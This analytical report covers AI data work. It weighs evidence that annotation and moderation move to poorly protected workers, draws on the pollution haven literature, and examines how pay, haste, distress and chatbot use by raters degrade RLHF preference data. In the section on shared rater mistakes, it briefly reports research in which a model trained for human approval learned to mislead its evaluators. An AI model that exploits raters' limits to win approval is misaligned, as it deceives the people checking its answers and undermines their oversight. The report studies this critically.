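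Other motives explain part of the pattern. The prison service wanted rehabilitation, Humans in the Loop wants to help refugees, and Chinese local governments want jobs in poor regions. In Finland, though, the need for Finnish speakers ruled out cheap workers abroad, and Vainu then found cheap workers in prison. The same could happen with other languages that few people speak outside a rich country. But Finnish prisons can't supply much labour. Only about 3,000 people were in closed prisons when Min covered the subject in 2024, and Metroc's own staff, including Virnala, were still labelling documents.

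## What the cases and cross-country data show together

In all six cases, at least some data work arrived where protection was weak. The answers to the other three questions vary much more.

| Case | Arrived when protection was weak? | Left after enforcement? | New place less protected? | Another cause as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Yes | No enforcement to test | Yes compared with Italy, probably compared with Brazil | Yes: poverty, education, internet access |
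| Nairobi to Accra | Yes, in practice | Moderation yes, annotation no | Yes, in practice | Partly: publicity, cost-cutting |
| Remotasks and expert hiring | Yes for Remotasks, mostly no for expert work | No known enforcement in Kenya; American hiring continued despite lawsuits | No for expert work, unknown for the tasks Kenya lost | Yes: skill, language, fear of fraud |
| Worldcoin | Yes | Yes, in Kenya and Brazil | Little sign of a move | Yes: a payment attracts more people where incomes are low |
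| Filming in India | Yes | No known order | No sign of a move | Yes for home recording, less so for factories |
| Prisoners, refugees and students | Yes | No known enforcement | Yes in Finland as regards pay, unclear elsewhere | Partly: language, rehabilitation, local jobs |

The agreement on where data work arrives is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any poor country or prison would have fit. It would be more informative to find a place with equally low wages and much better enforcement that data work had avoided, but none of the cases includes one.

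Authorities or courts restricted data collection in only two of the cases, and both times it stopped. Majorel couldn't moderate for Meta in Nairobi after the court order of March 2023, and Worldcoin stopped scanning in Kenya and Brazil. These orders were outright bans, whereas most labour law makes an employer pay for things like sick leave, counselling or overtime and lets it decide whether to keep the work there. We can learn very little from these cases about what happens to data work when protection only becomes more expensive. The closest example is Meta's annotation contract with Sama, which stayed in Nairobi for three years while both companies faced lawsuits there.

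The same work can also be traced from one group of people to another in only two cases. Facebook moderation moved from Nairobi to Accra, and Vainu gave Finnish prisoners a kind of labelling work that interns had done before. Both moves fit the claim, although Finnish officials looked after the prisoners in other ways. In the remaining cases, the work either grew in several places at once or could no longer be traced.

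Weak protection explains what companies did after they arrived better than it explains why they came. It let Remotasks leave Kenya at a few days' notice, for example, and let Indian factories put cameras on their tailors without paying them.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Four of the six cases involve Kenya. It has a lot of data work, but it also has independent judges, English-speaking workers whom foreign reporters can easily interview, and lawyers willing to sue Meta. A vocational student in Gansu doesn't have comparable access to courts, foreign reporters or lawyers.

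Speaking up is risky even in Kenya. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, the African Content Moderators Union and its academic partners asked data workers about the problems they faced. Of the 63 who answered, 52 mentioned fear of reprisal and 42 strict confidentiality agreements. The union reports that the industry has blacklisted several union spokespeople. Reporters therefore depend heavily on people who have already lost their jobs.

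News coverage probably misses many relocations. Meta kept the Accra site secret, and its location might still be unknown if the moderators there had all obeyed their employer and kept quiet. Finding more such relocations would strengthen the claim that the work moves toward the least protected people. But well-run sites and contracts that stay in place also rarely make the news, and counting them would weaken it.

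Uneven reporting could make departures look much more or less common than they are. In an invented example, enforcement tightens around 100 contracts, and 20 leave while 80 stay. If reporters learn of half the departures and one in twenty of the contracts that stay, they will know of 10 departures and 4 contracts that stayed, so 71 percent of contracts will appear to leave when the true figure is 20 percent. If companies instead hide all but one of the departures, and workers at a fifth of the remaining sites feel safe enough to talk, reporters will know of 1 departure and 16 contracts that stayed, and the apparent rate will be only 6 percent.

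Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. More exposés won't help, because they would come from the same places. Settling the question would take data that doesn't depend on anybody complaining.

### A map of data work in Africa

The same project produced the first broad map of the industry in Africa. Between August 2024 and March 2025, the union, researchers and PersonalData.IO, a data rights group, went through company websites and added what the union's members knew from their own jobs. This knowledge was essential because companies change names and often hide what they do.

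Of the 17 firms identified, six have headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, one in the Middle East and one in South-east Asia. Only ten of them have active operations in Africa. Those ten operate in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, a figure usually attributed to all 17 firms. Information about clients was available for just seven firms. Most of their clients were North American or European, but some were African, such as Standard Bank and Vodacom.

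The map is a poor guide to how much data work each country does. It lists 82,000 employees for Majorel Kenya, but TechCabal reported about 1,200 in 2023, so the larger figure probably covers the whole company. It lists 3,047,956 for another firm, Africashore, which is more than any private company employs. A country with ten annotators also counts the same as one with ten thousand. Many of the firms also run call centres, so some of the 43 countries may have hardly any data work.

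Still, the map is useful evidence of how easily work could move. A firm with offices in a dozen countries can move a project between them without building anything, and a firm that uses only remote workers doesn't need offices to do so.

The questionnaire covers far fewer places than the map it accompanied. The union sent it through its own network, and 81 people replied. All but three had worked as content moderators, and 67 were unemployed at the time. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya, and of the 68 who named their employers, 48 had worked for Sama. It is therefore largely a survey of former Sama moderators, and the researchers call it exploratory.

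These people reported bad working conditions. Sixty-one percent worked more than eight hours a day, although only 44 percent had contracts for that many. Fifteen had contracts of less than three months, and 14 of them had worked for Sama. Of the 58 people who answered the question about pay, 47 (81 percent) earned $500 a month or less, while average earnings in Kenya are about $590. The paper's figure of 42 leaves out five people who earned under $100.

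The researchers conclude that companies move this work to Africa mainly to save on wages, and that the same motive keeps protection weak. They may well be right, but they didn't ask any firm why it chose Africa, and they had no data on countries that firms considered and rejected. Their main evidence for the wage motive is that firms hire university graduates for work they treat as unskilled, but a shortage of graduate jobs would produce the same result.

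### Egypt

*Data Work in Egypt* covers people who work from home. Myriam Raymond and colleagues posted a questionnaire in Arabic as a task on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker, and received 639 complete responses between May and September 2024. They held ten small focus groups in 2025.

Respondents earned $1.22 an hour on the platforms, slightly more than the national average of $1.01, but worked on them for only about 12 hours a week. Their platform earnings averaged about $59 a month, so the report's conclusion that they earn less than half the minimum wage of about $147 a month is misleading. Someone who could find 40 hours of tasks a week at the same rate would make about $211 a month. Few people can, and almost half of respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month. As in Venezuela, the shortage of tasks seems to be at least as serious a problem as the hourly rate.

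Most respondents had found the platforms by searching the internet, which suggests that Egyptians approached the platforms first. An engineering graduate in Alexandria could open a Clickworker account without the company having compared Egypt's labour law with Morocco's. But platforms do decide which tasks each country gets. One participant complained of getting $20 for tasks that paid $450 abroad, an estimate that nobody has checked.

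The labour law Egypt passed in 2025 still leaves platform workers without a guaranteed minimum wage or a way to resolve disputes. That gave platforms no reason to leave, so the law can't be used to test whether protection drives work away.

### Madagascar

French AI companies chose Madagascar more deliberately. Researchers writing in The Conversation began with 30 founders and employees of 22 Paris firms, and learned that most of the data work went to Malagasy contractors. They then interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten companies in Madagascar and collected 296 questionnaires from data workers. Most workers earned between €96 and €126 a month, while their team supervisors, usually also Malagasy, earned eight to ten times as much.

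Outsourcing from France to Madagascar began before the AI industry existed. Madagascar created tax-free zones for textile companies in 1989, and French digital publishers began arriving soon after. Of the 48 businesses that now offer digital services in these zones, 26 have French owners and nine have Malagasy owners. Casilli and colleagues found that local companies added data work to the phone support, remote sales and data entry they were already selling abroad.

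Labour law in Madagascar protects workers much less than French law does, unions are weak, and many workers don't know their rights. A French start-up that sends its images there gets this weak protection along with low wages, tax breaks, fluent French and experienced contractors. The interviews can't show how much each of these attracts start-ups. The contractors were there before the AI companies, so it is unlikely that those companies searched the world for lax labour law. But lax law may have helped to attract the call centres thirty years ago.

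*The problem with annotation. Human labour and outsourcing between France and Madagascar* (2023) concludes from this research that commercial AI moves service work to poorer countries instead of automating it. This describes the French companies' supply chain well, but it is less clear that anyone in France would otherwise have had the jobs, because many of the tasks didn't exist before the start-ups did.

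About 26 percent of people in Madagascar speak French, compared with 3 percent in Egypt, and Tubaro and colleagues found that data companies in Cairo served clients in China and the Gulf rather than French ones. Wages and protection are low in both countries, so language and old business ties probably explain which poor country gets a French contract, but not why the contract goes to a poor country at all.

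Tubaro and colleagues also found a reason for companies to avoid the least protected workers. Clients with confidential or sensitive work tended to prefer firms with offices, supervisors and employment contracts to anonymous platform workers. For example, some French shops had "smart" cameras that were supposed to detect shoplifting automatically, but people on the outskirts of Antananarivo were watching the footage. A company hiding this wants discreet workers, and it gets them partly by offering more secure jobs. The jobs are still badly paid, but a company that cared only about avoiding labour law would have used a platform.

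### Why better counts wouldn't identify the cause

None of this research tracks how much data work each country does from year to year. Official statistics can't provide these figures because they have no proper category for data work, as Tubaro points out. The Online Labour Index can't either, because it covered online freelancing in general and ended in 2024.

Even a perfect index would not show why a country's share changed, as in the simple model of countries A and B. If Kenya's share fell in the six months after a court ruling, the ruling might not be the cause. The shilling might have risen in those months, or one large client might have automated its moderation.

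### Lessons from the pollution haven debate

Economists have argued about a very similar question since the early 1990s, when the United States, Canada and Mexico negotiated a free trade agreement. Critics expected dirty factories to move to Mexico, where environmental rules were looser. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, complains that researchers kept confusing two different claims:

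- **The pollution haven effect:** when a country tightens its environmental rules, it exports fewer dirty goods or imports more of them.
- **The pollution haven hypothesis:** when trade becomes freer, dirty industries move from strict countries to lax ones.

The hypothesis that an industry moves to the places with the weakest regulation can be true only if stricter regulation has a strong effect in driving work away. But that effect can exist without the hypothesis being true, because wages, skills or raw materials may matter more than regulation. The same goes for data work. Kenya could lose a tenth of its contracts because of stricter enforcement while data work as a whole shifted toward richer countries because developers wanted more chemists. Enforcement would then have driven work away from Kenya, but the industry wouldn't be moving toward the least protected people.

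*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) is one of the leading attempts to measure the effect. It covers about 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986, when the cost of complying with pollution rules roughly doubled as a share of the average industry's value added. Levinson and Taylor compared each industry with itself over time to see whether imports grew fastest where these costs had risen most.

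Imports did grow faster in those industries. In the preferred estimates, a 1 percent rise in an industry's pollution costs led to 0.4 percent more net imports from Mexico and 0.6 percent more from Canada. For the average industry, this effect accounted for about 10 percent of the growth in trade over the decade. With Mexico, for example, higher pollution costs added about $14 million to net imports, while total trade in both directions grew by $154 million. The effect was substantial, but most of the growth had other causes. It was probably larger in the few industries whose costs rose most.

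Regulation pushed some production out of the United States, but not particularly toward the country with the weakest rules. The effect was at least as large in Canada, a rich country with strict rules of its own, as in Mexico.

Levinson and Taylor also found that the effect disappeared or even reversed when they compared industries with one another instead of following each one over time. Such comparisons can mislead because industries differ in ways that nobody measures, such as how close they need to be to raw materials, and because regulation changes which companies are left to measure. If the dirtiest half of an industry moves abroad, the remaining half will have lower average pollution costs, so the industry's costs will seem to fall just as imports rise. Similarly, if the contractors with the worst labour disputes left Nairobi after a ruling, those that remained would spend less on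 lawyers and settlements on average, and Kenya would look cheaper just as it was losing work.

There is reason to expect a larger effect for data work than for most factories. Ederington, Levinson and Minier, in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that the industries with the highest pollution costs are also the hardest to move, which hides the effect in averages. The effect was clear when they looked at polluting industries that can move easily, and at imports from developing countries. An annotation firm can move more easily than almost any factory, since the main thing it leaves behind is a trained workforce.

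### A clear case of displacement

For a long time there was little direct evidence that regulation pushed dirty production from rich countries to poorer ones. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) gives a good example from car battery recycling, which releases lead. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air by a factor of ten, while Mexico left its own limit unchanged.

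American exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008 but had grown fourfold by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican battery recyclers grew by 62 percent between 2003 and 2008 and by 243 percent between 2008 and 2013. Growth at other plants in the same broad sector fell from 78 percent to slightly below zero, so a general boom can't explain the change. The harm also moved to Mexico, where the rate of low birthweight among babies born within two miles of the plants rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.5 percent, compared with babies born slightly farther away.

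This is far better evidence than anything available for data work, because the rule changed sharply on a known date in one country and not in the other, and there were similar plants that the rule didn't affect. Customs officials also recorded every shipment of batteries, whereas nobody records batches of images sent from San Francisco to Nairobi one month and to Kampala the next. It also helped that international rules on hazardous waste left Canada and Mexico as the only legal destinations for the batteries.

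### How to settle the question for data work

A comparable study of data work would need records of individual contracts. For each one, the researchers would have to know the client, the type and language of the task, the place where people did it, the monthly hours, the price and the share of work the client accepted. They would need these records for at least a year or two on either side of a change in enforcement, and from countries where enforcement hadn't changed. The basic calculation is simple:

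effect of enforcement = change in hours where enforcement tightened − change in hours where it did not

For instance, suppose that Kenyan contractors sell 100,000 hours of work a month before a ruling and 70,000 a year later. Over the same period, contractors in a comparison country go from 100,000 to 90,000 because demand is falling everywhere. The ruling would then have cost Kenya about 20,000 hours a month. (These numbers are invented too.)

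But choosing a comparison country is difficult. If 10,000 of Kenya's lost hours went to Uganda, and researchers used Uganda for comparison, Uganda's total would have stayed at 100,000 and the ruling would seem to have reduced Kenya's hours by 30,000. The ideal comparison country would face the same changes in demand as Kenya but be unable to take Kenya's work. Few countries meet both requirements, so researchers would need several imperfect ones. They could also compare tasks within Kenya, since the March 2023 court order restricted moderation for Meta but not annotation.

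The researchers would then have to adjust for anything else that changed at the same time and affected where clients send work. The most important factors are probably local wages, the exchange rate, and the price and reliability of internet access. Language doesn't change from month to month, but it limits where a task can go, so for Swahili moderation they should compare only places that have Swahili speakers.

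The date chosen for the start of enforcement also matters. After Daniel Motaung sued, but before the first ruling against Meta, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content. A study that dated enforcement from the ruling would treat Sama's decision as unrelated to the courts. American battery recyclers also had warning, because the regulator opened the debate on the new lead limit more than a year before it took effect. The researchers should therefore check whether work began to leave when someone filed a lawsuit, when a judge ruled, or before either.

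Sama would be a bad firm to build the study around, because it faced lawsuits, bad publicity and an unhappy client at the same time. Kenyan contractors that never worked for Meta would be a much better test. The rulings made it more likely that these contractors' workers could sue a foreign client, but no newspaper had published an exposé of the contractors. If they lost contracts too, publicity would be a much less likely explanation.

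This would measure only the data-work version of the pollution haven effect. To test whether work generally moves to the least protected people, the researchers would have to trace where the lost hours went and check whether they went to places with weaker protection more often than wages, language and skill would predict. The claim would be supported if Kenya's lost hours went mostly to places with similar wages and weaker courts, but not if they went wherever the currency had just fallen.

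The main obstacle is access, since contracts are confidential and companies have little to gain from such a study, but the method is practical. *Trade Tensions Meet the Gig Economy* (2026) uses a gig platform's records to examine what happened in Japan after Chinese travel to the country halved in 2025. It compares prefectures that were more and less exposed to the fall, and finds that posted wages fell in 14 of the 15 occupations with the most postings, although the drop was statistically significant in only five. Minimum wages were changing at the same time, so part of the analysis adjusts for when they changed in each prefecture. The shock was a loss of customers rather than a court ruling, and the workers were in places like restaurants and shops. But data-work platforms must keep similar records of who did each task, where and for how much, because they need them to pay people.

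## How working conditions affect the quality of feedback

If tired, rushed or frightened people give bad feedback, AI developers have a selfish reason to avoid places where nobody protects workers. How strong that reason is depends on the kind of mistakes these conditions cause. A developer can make up for random mistakes by buying more labels, but more labels don't help if most of its raters are wrong in the same direction.

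### How preference feedback trains a model

A rater sees a question and two of a chatbot's answers, and picks the better one. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, though few could give an answer an exact score. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The reward model can score millions of answers that no person reads, so the raters' tastes and mistakes affect far more than the answers they judged.

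Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50 percent. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both would not change the probability. The gap equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share who prefer A divided by the share who prefer B. If 80 percent of careful raters prefer A, the gap is ln(80/20), or 1.39. Training a reward model is therefore a form of logistic regression, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

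The formula treats disagreement as a sign that two answers are close in quality, even when raters disagreed because half of them were exhausted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgments, not facts, and depend on the instructions, the raters' culture and the time they had.

### What random mistakes cost

Suppose 80 percent of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, but inattention reverses a fifth of all labels at random. A is then preferred in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the labels. The estimated gap between the answers, in log-odds, falls from 1.39 to 0.75, so A looks only moderately better than B.

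| Labels reversed | Share choosing A | Estimated score gap | Labels needed to detect a small preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column depends on how far A's share is from 50 percent. Reversing a fifth of the labels shrinks that distance to 60 percent of its true size. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so it grows by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8. For example, it takes roughly 400 careful labels to be fairly sure that a 55 percent preference is real. With a fifth of the labels reversed, the preference looks like 53 percent, and it takes about 1,100.

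A developer that knows the error rate can correct the estimate: (0.68 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for training chatbots and suggests that in most real data, 5 to 20 percent of labels are wrong. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) puts the figure above 20 percent for some datasets. The correction removes the bias, but the developer still needs the extra labels.

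Reward models still work quite well when some of their training labels are randomly wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels scored 0.843 on a standard test where guessing scores about 0.5. It scored 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones, and 0.757 when half were. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels is roughly like reversing a quarter of them. In a test described in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels, and the results still followed almost the same trend as with clean labels. However, according to the theory behind that trend, more comparisons are needed when labels are noisy.

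A developer can therefore save money by buying careless labels. If a careful label costs $1, labels with 20 percent random errors save money at any price below about 36 cents. Random mistakes alone give the developer little reason to avoid the cheapest supplier.

### Mistakes that raters share

If raters have no time to check facts and pick whichever answer sounds more confident, even a million of their labels would only train the reward model to score confident-sounding answers higher with more precision.

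Averaging many labels may not remove a mistake, even if only some raters make it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which raters produce a fifth of the labels under bad conditions, and those conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. This raises the overall share of such answers by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, from 50 to 53 percent, and buying more labels does not reduce the error.

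That shift adds only 0.12 to the score gap, but training the chatbot can magnify its effect. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the shift multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving the favoured answer over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3.

Raters who work under the same conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Suppose 1,000 people work in five offices of 200, and the correlation between the judgments of people in the same office is 0.1. Together they provide only as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48, independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, but outsourcing firms put hundreds of people in one building with the same managers and targets.

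A chatbot can also learn to exploit its raters' limits. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how well people could check a model's answers before and after it was trained for human approval. Depending on the task, 71 to 90 percent of the evaluators made more mistakes after the training. Those who checked answers to questions used their full three minutes both times, so laziness doesn't explain the mistakes. The model had become better at persuading people than at being right. Shorter deadlines would probably make this worse, because a rater with less time has to rely more on how an answer sounds.

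### Hurry and piece rates

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, asked 30 Americans to name the breed of dog in each of 250 photographs. People who saw each photograph for a tenth of a second got 88.3 percent right on average, and those who had a full second got 97.8 percent. Those who had two and a half seconds did slightly worse than the one-second group, perhaps from boredom. When the dog was small in the picture, the gap widened, with the fastest group getting 68.8 percent right and the one-second group 95 percent. Time pressure can therefore produce shared mistakes, because people in a hurry struggle with the same cases.

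A tenth of a second is an extreme limit, but raters don't always get the minutes they need to judge a long chatbot answer. In 2023, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarised a Bloomberg report that thousands of contractors were reviewing answers from Google's chatbot Bard at "breakneck speeds", some for $14 an hour. Google said it had other ways of improving Bard, according to Fortune (2023).

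Piece rates create time pressure even without a deadline. At 30 cents an item, someone who spends 90 seconds on each earns $12 an hour, and someone who spends three minutes earns $6. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation research, recommends hourly rates based on how long people actually take, because flat payments reward speed over accuracy.

The best recent comparison, from IBM, is *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025). It followed two groups who wrote difficult test conversations for a chatbot. Seven people worked for IBM, earned an hourly wage and could message the researchers. Another 40 worked through an annotation company, which paid them only for accepted conversations and relayed all their questions.

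At first, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. After the researchers explained what they wanted, the IBM group's conversations needed an average of 7.0 corrections to the chatbot's answers, while the outside group's needed 3.0. More corrections meant a harder test. The annotation company rejected 309 of its workers' 800 conversations, and IBM then accepted 69 percent of a sample of the rest. If that sample was typical, about 42 percent of the outside group's work was usable. IBM accepted 87 percent of its own group's conversations.

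This was not a controlled experiment. The IBM group had much more experience, and its members did the reviewing themselves. But both groups earned well above the minimum wage, so low pay can't explain the difference. Paying only for accepted work and keeping workers away from the client are more likely causes.

Fatigue and scheduling can also matter more than speed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the mood of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They were no more likely to disagree on the tweets they labelled fastest. But two of the three increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, and the later batches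 overlapped with tests and coursework deadlines.

Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. The higher figure is suspiciously good. The students may have been sitting together and comparing answers, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels were accurate.

### Unclear instructions and fear of rejection

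When a client on Amazon Mechanical Turk rejects a piece of work, the worker loses the payment and some of their reputation. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of this threat by asking 1,000 workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. They told some workers that they would get paid if they found just one. When no bonus was offered, these workers found an average of 1.5 fewer typos than workers without the guarantee.

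Insecurity can thus make people work harder, so better treatment may not always produce better data. Unlike correcting typos, however, a preference task often has no right answer. Suppose the instructions ask for the more "helpful" answer without explaining whether a thorough one beats a short one. If the client keeps rejecting a rater's work without explanation, she will start guessing what the client likes, and so will her colleagues. They would then agree more often, and the developer might take this for an improvement.

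This argument is plausible, but direct evidence from preference raters is thin. An older study that Ho and colleagues describe compared four ways of tying pay to performance, and only punishing workers for disagreeing with other workers made a detectable difference. Fear of disagreeing can also hide bad instructions. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disagreement often reveals something the task's designers missed.

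Task design can change workers' answers even when no one threatens them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 Americans check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. That group reported fewer errors than the others and missed more wrong figures, but it also rejected fewer correct ones, so its overall accuracy didn't suffer.

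People in the experiment caught 82 percent of the errors in which a digit was wrong, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Clearer training would probably have helped more than closer supervision.

### Does higher pay improve accuracy?

Higher pay increases how much work people do more reliably than it improves their accuracy. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Mason and Watts (2009) in which better-paid workers completed more tasks but did not do them any better. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 359 workers on Mechanical Turk, neither starting pay nor raises substantially affected performance, but pay did predict who would drop out.

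Other experiments also found that higher pay improved accuracy. Adding a dollar to a 50-cent payment led the proofreaders to find 1.3 more typos, whether or not the dollar depended on their performance. In 2023, *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* reported that people paid more than a base rate of $7.25 an hour, up to double that rate, were more accurate and less likely to quit. But in the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no effect.

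These results are consistent if pay helps mainly when more effort produces a better answer. A bonus may lead someone to read an article twice and find more typos, but it won't quickly teach a rater chemistry. In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* (2022), workers also linked pay to effort, saying that people rush underpaid tasks to reach a decent hourly wage.

Pay may affect the quality of feedback more over months than over an hour. In Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking the accuracy of statements improved with practice, until the AI assistance that had helped them at first no longer did. If low pay makes raters leave, the developer keeps losing experienced raters and training new ones.

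In most of these experiments, the workers were in the United States and earned several dollars an hour. None of the experiments tested what happens when people earn 45 cents an hour or when a platform withholds their earnings, so they can't show that very low pay is harmless.

### Chatbots that do the rater's work

Crowdworkers who are paid a fixed sum per answer can earn much more by having a chatbot write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Among the most experienced, 60 percent had noticed it, so others may have missed it. Nine of the researchers said they had used AI to answer the survey. Two earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that roughly a third of crowdworkers use chatbots for written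 answers.

No method reliably detects chatbot use. The 44 researchers mostly looked for a chatbot-like style or suspiciously fast work, and 17 of them rejected answers they suspected. Some treated very fluent or generic writing as a warning sign, so an honest worker who writes careful, formal English could lose her pay.

Chatbots' answers resemble one another more than people's do, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out. If raters also use chatbots to choose between two answers, the developer is paying for human judgments but receiving a chatbot's. Nobody knows how common this is, because the surveys cover written answers rather than preference ratings.

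From March 2023 to April 2024, contributors flooded a Scale AI programme for Google with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT-style models, according to leaked documents described in Futurism's summary of an investigation by the magazine Inc. The programme was supposed to employ experts. Scale told Inc. that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything, as quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* attributes the problem to mass hiring without proper vetting. Even if the safeguards worked, Scale was spending time and money filtering out work it should never have received.

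### Distress from violent material

Kenyan moderators developed post-traumatic stress disorder after watching violent videos for Facebook. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that such distress could also change how people rate chatbots. They predict that raters under lasting strain will favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional support, even when a good answer would move on to practical help. Raters would share this mistake, which would mostly affect conversations about grief, loneliness or suicide.

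Raters' distress could come from the preference task itself, if many of the prompts describe abuse or self-harm. It could also come from other work, since an outsourcing firm may move people between content moderation and rating chatbots. No published data show how often either happens, and there is no direct evidence yet that distress has changed any model.

A developer could check this with records it may already have. If raters choose the sympathetic answer more often as they see more disturbing material, while the types of prompt and the instructions stay the same, distress is a likely cause.

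### Differences in culture and values

Raters who work in good conditions may still want different things than the model's users do. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Anthropic's raters were mostly white crowdworkers, and that any group's feedback will reflect views about language that some users don't share. Other researchers have found that annotators' beliefs affect which posts they call toxic.

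Averaging can hide these differences. In a hypothetical example, 70 percent of raters in one country prefer a blunt answer to a polite one, and 30 percent do in another. If both countries have the same number of raters, the combined share is 50 percent. The reward model then learns to score the two answers equally, which is wrong for both countries.

More diverse raters can improve a model if the developer keeps track of who prefers what. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work in which models that preserved individual annotators' views did better on subjective tasks than models trained on the majority's answer. Rented accounts undermine this, because when a Kenyan works through a Canadian's account, the developer will record the Kenyan's preferences as Canadian.

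Gao and colleagues tried a more demanding approach, holding workshops in which journalists and activists jointly annotated news about violence against women in several languages. The participants discussed the categories as well as applying them, and settled on what the researchers call a "tactical consensus". This gives annotators far more influence than they usually have, but it would be very slow for the hundreds of thousands of comparisons that a reward model may need.

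### How much checking can repair

Developers have good tools for catching careless work, such as hiding questions with known answers among the real ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each person did nine preference tasks, including two hidden tests that helped identify the more accurate raters.

Another tool is voting. When Lim and colleagues kept only the photographs on which at least two of three workers agreed, even the group that saw each one for a tenth of a second was more than 99 percent accurate. But only 161 of the 250 photographs passed for that group, compared with 212 for the group that had a full second. The accuracy came partly from discarding the hard cases, which are often the ones a developer most needs.

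Checking also costs money. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples to decide whether "they" meant one person or several. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost less, at $68.75, and seemed more accurate, although the student group was too small to be sure.

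Neither tool catches a mistake that the client makes too. If the person who writes the hidden questions also prefers confident answers, the raters who pass will be the ones who share that preference.

### Poor conditions are not a nationality

Americans made most of the mistakes in these experiments, including those with the dog photographs and the emissions tables. If a developer finds Kenyan labels worse than American ones, the difference may come from paying 45 cents an hour instead of $15, or from using an old phone instead of a good computer. The platform that limited Venezuelans' tasks complained about their work, but researchers blamed power cuts and slow connections.

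Workers with low pay and weak protection aren't necessarily low-skilled either. Most of the Venezuelans in the three-country survey had a university degree, and Vainu preferred labels made by Finnish prisoners to those it usually bought on Mechanical Turk.

A fair comparison would give people in two countries the same task, equipment, instructions and pay relative to local wages. The closest evidence is in *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk*, where Litman reports that pay didn't affect the consistency of survey answers from either American or Indian workers. Litman was writing for CloudResearch, which sells services to researchers who use such workers. Nationality can matter when a task depends on language, but not always in favour of rich countries, since few Americans could label a tweet in Setswana.

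### AI-generated feedback

Developers can also get labels from another AI model. By early 2025, several studies had found that language models matched or beat crowdworkers at many labelling tasks, according to *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025). IBM's reviewers accepted 53 of 75 AI-generated conversations, about the same share as they accepted from the outside workers, although the AI's conversations were less varied.

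People still do better in some cases. In experiments at Google DeepMind, an AI rater was more accurate overall than the human raters. But in the cases where the AI was least confident, it got 60.5 percent right and people got 71.3 percent. Sending those cases to people and leaving the rest to the AI gave better results than using either alone. On the Setswana tweets, the best model tested, GPT-5, scored only 62.2 out of 100. That model is more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

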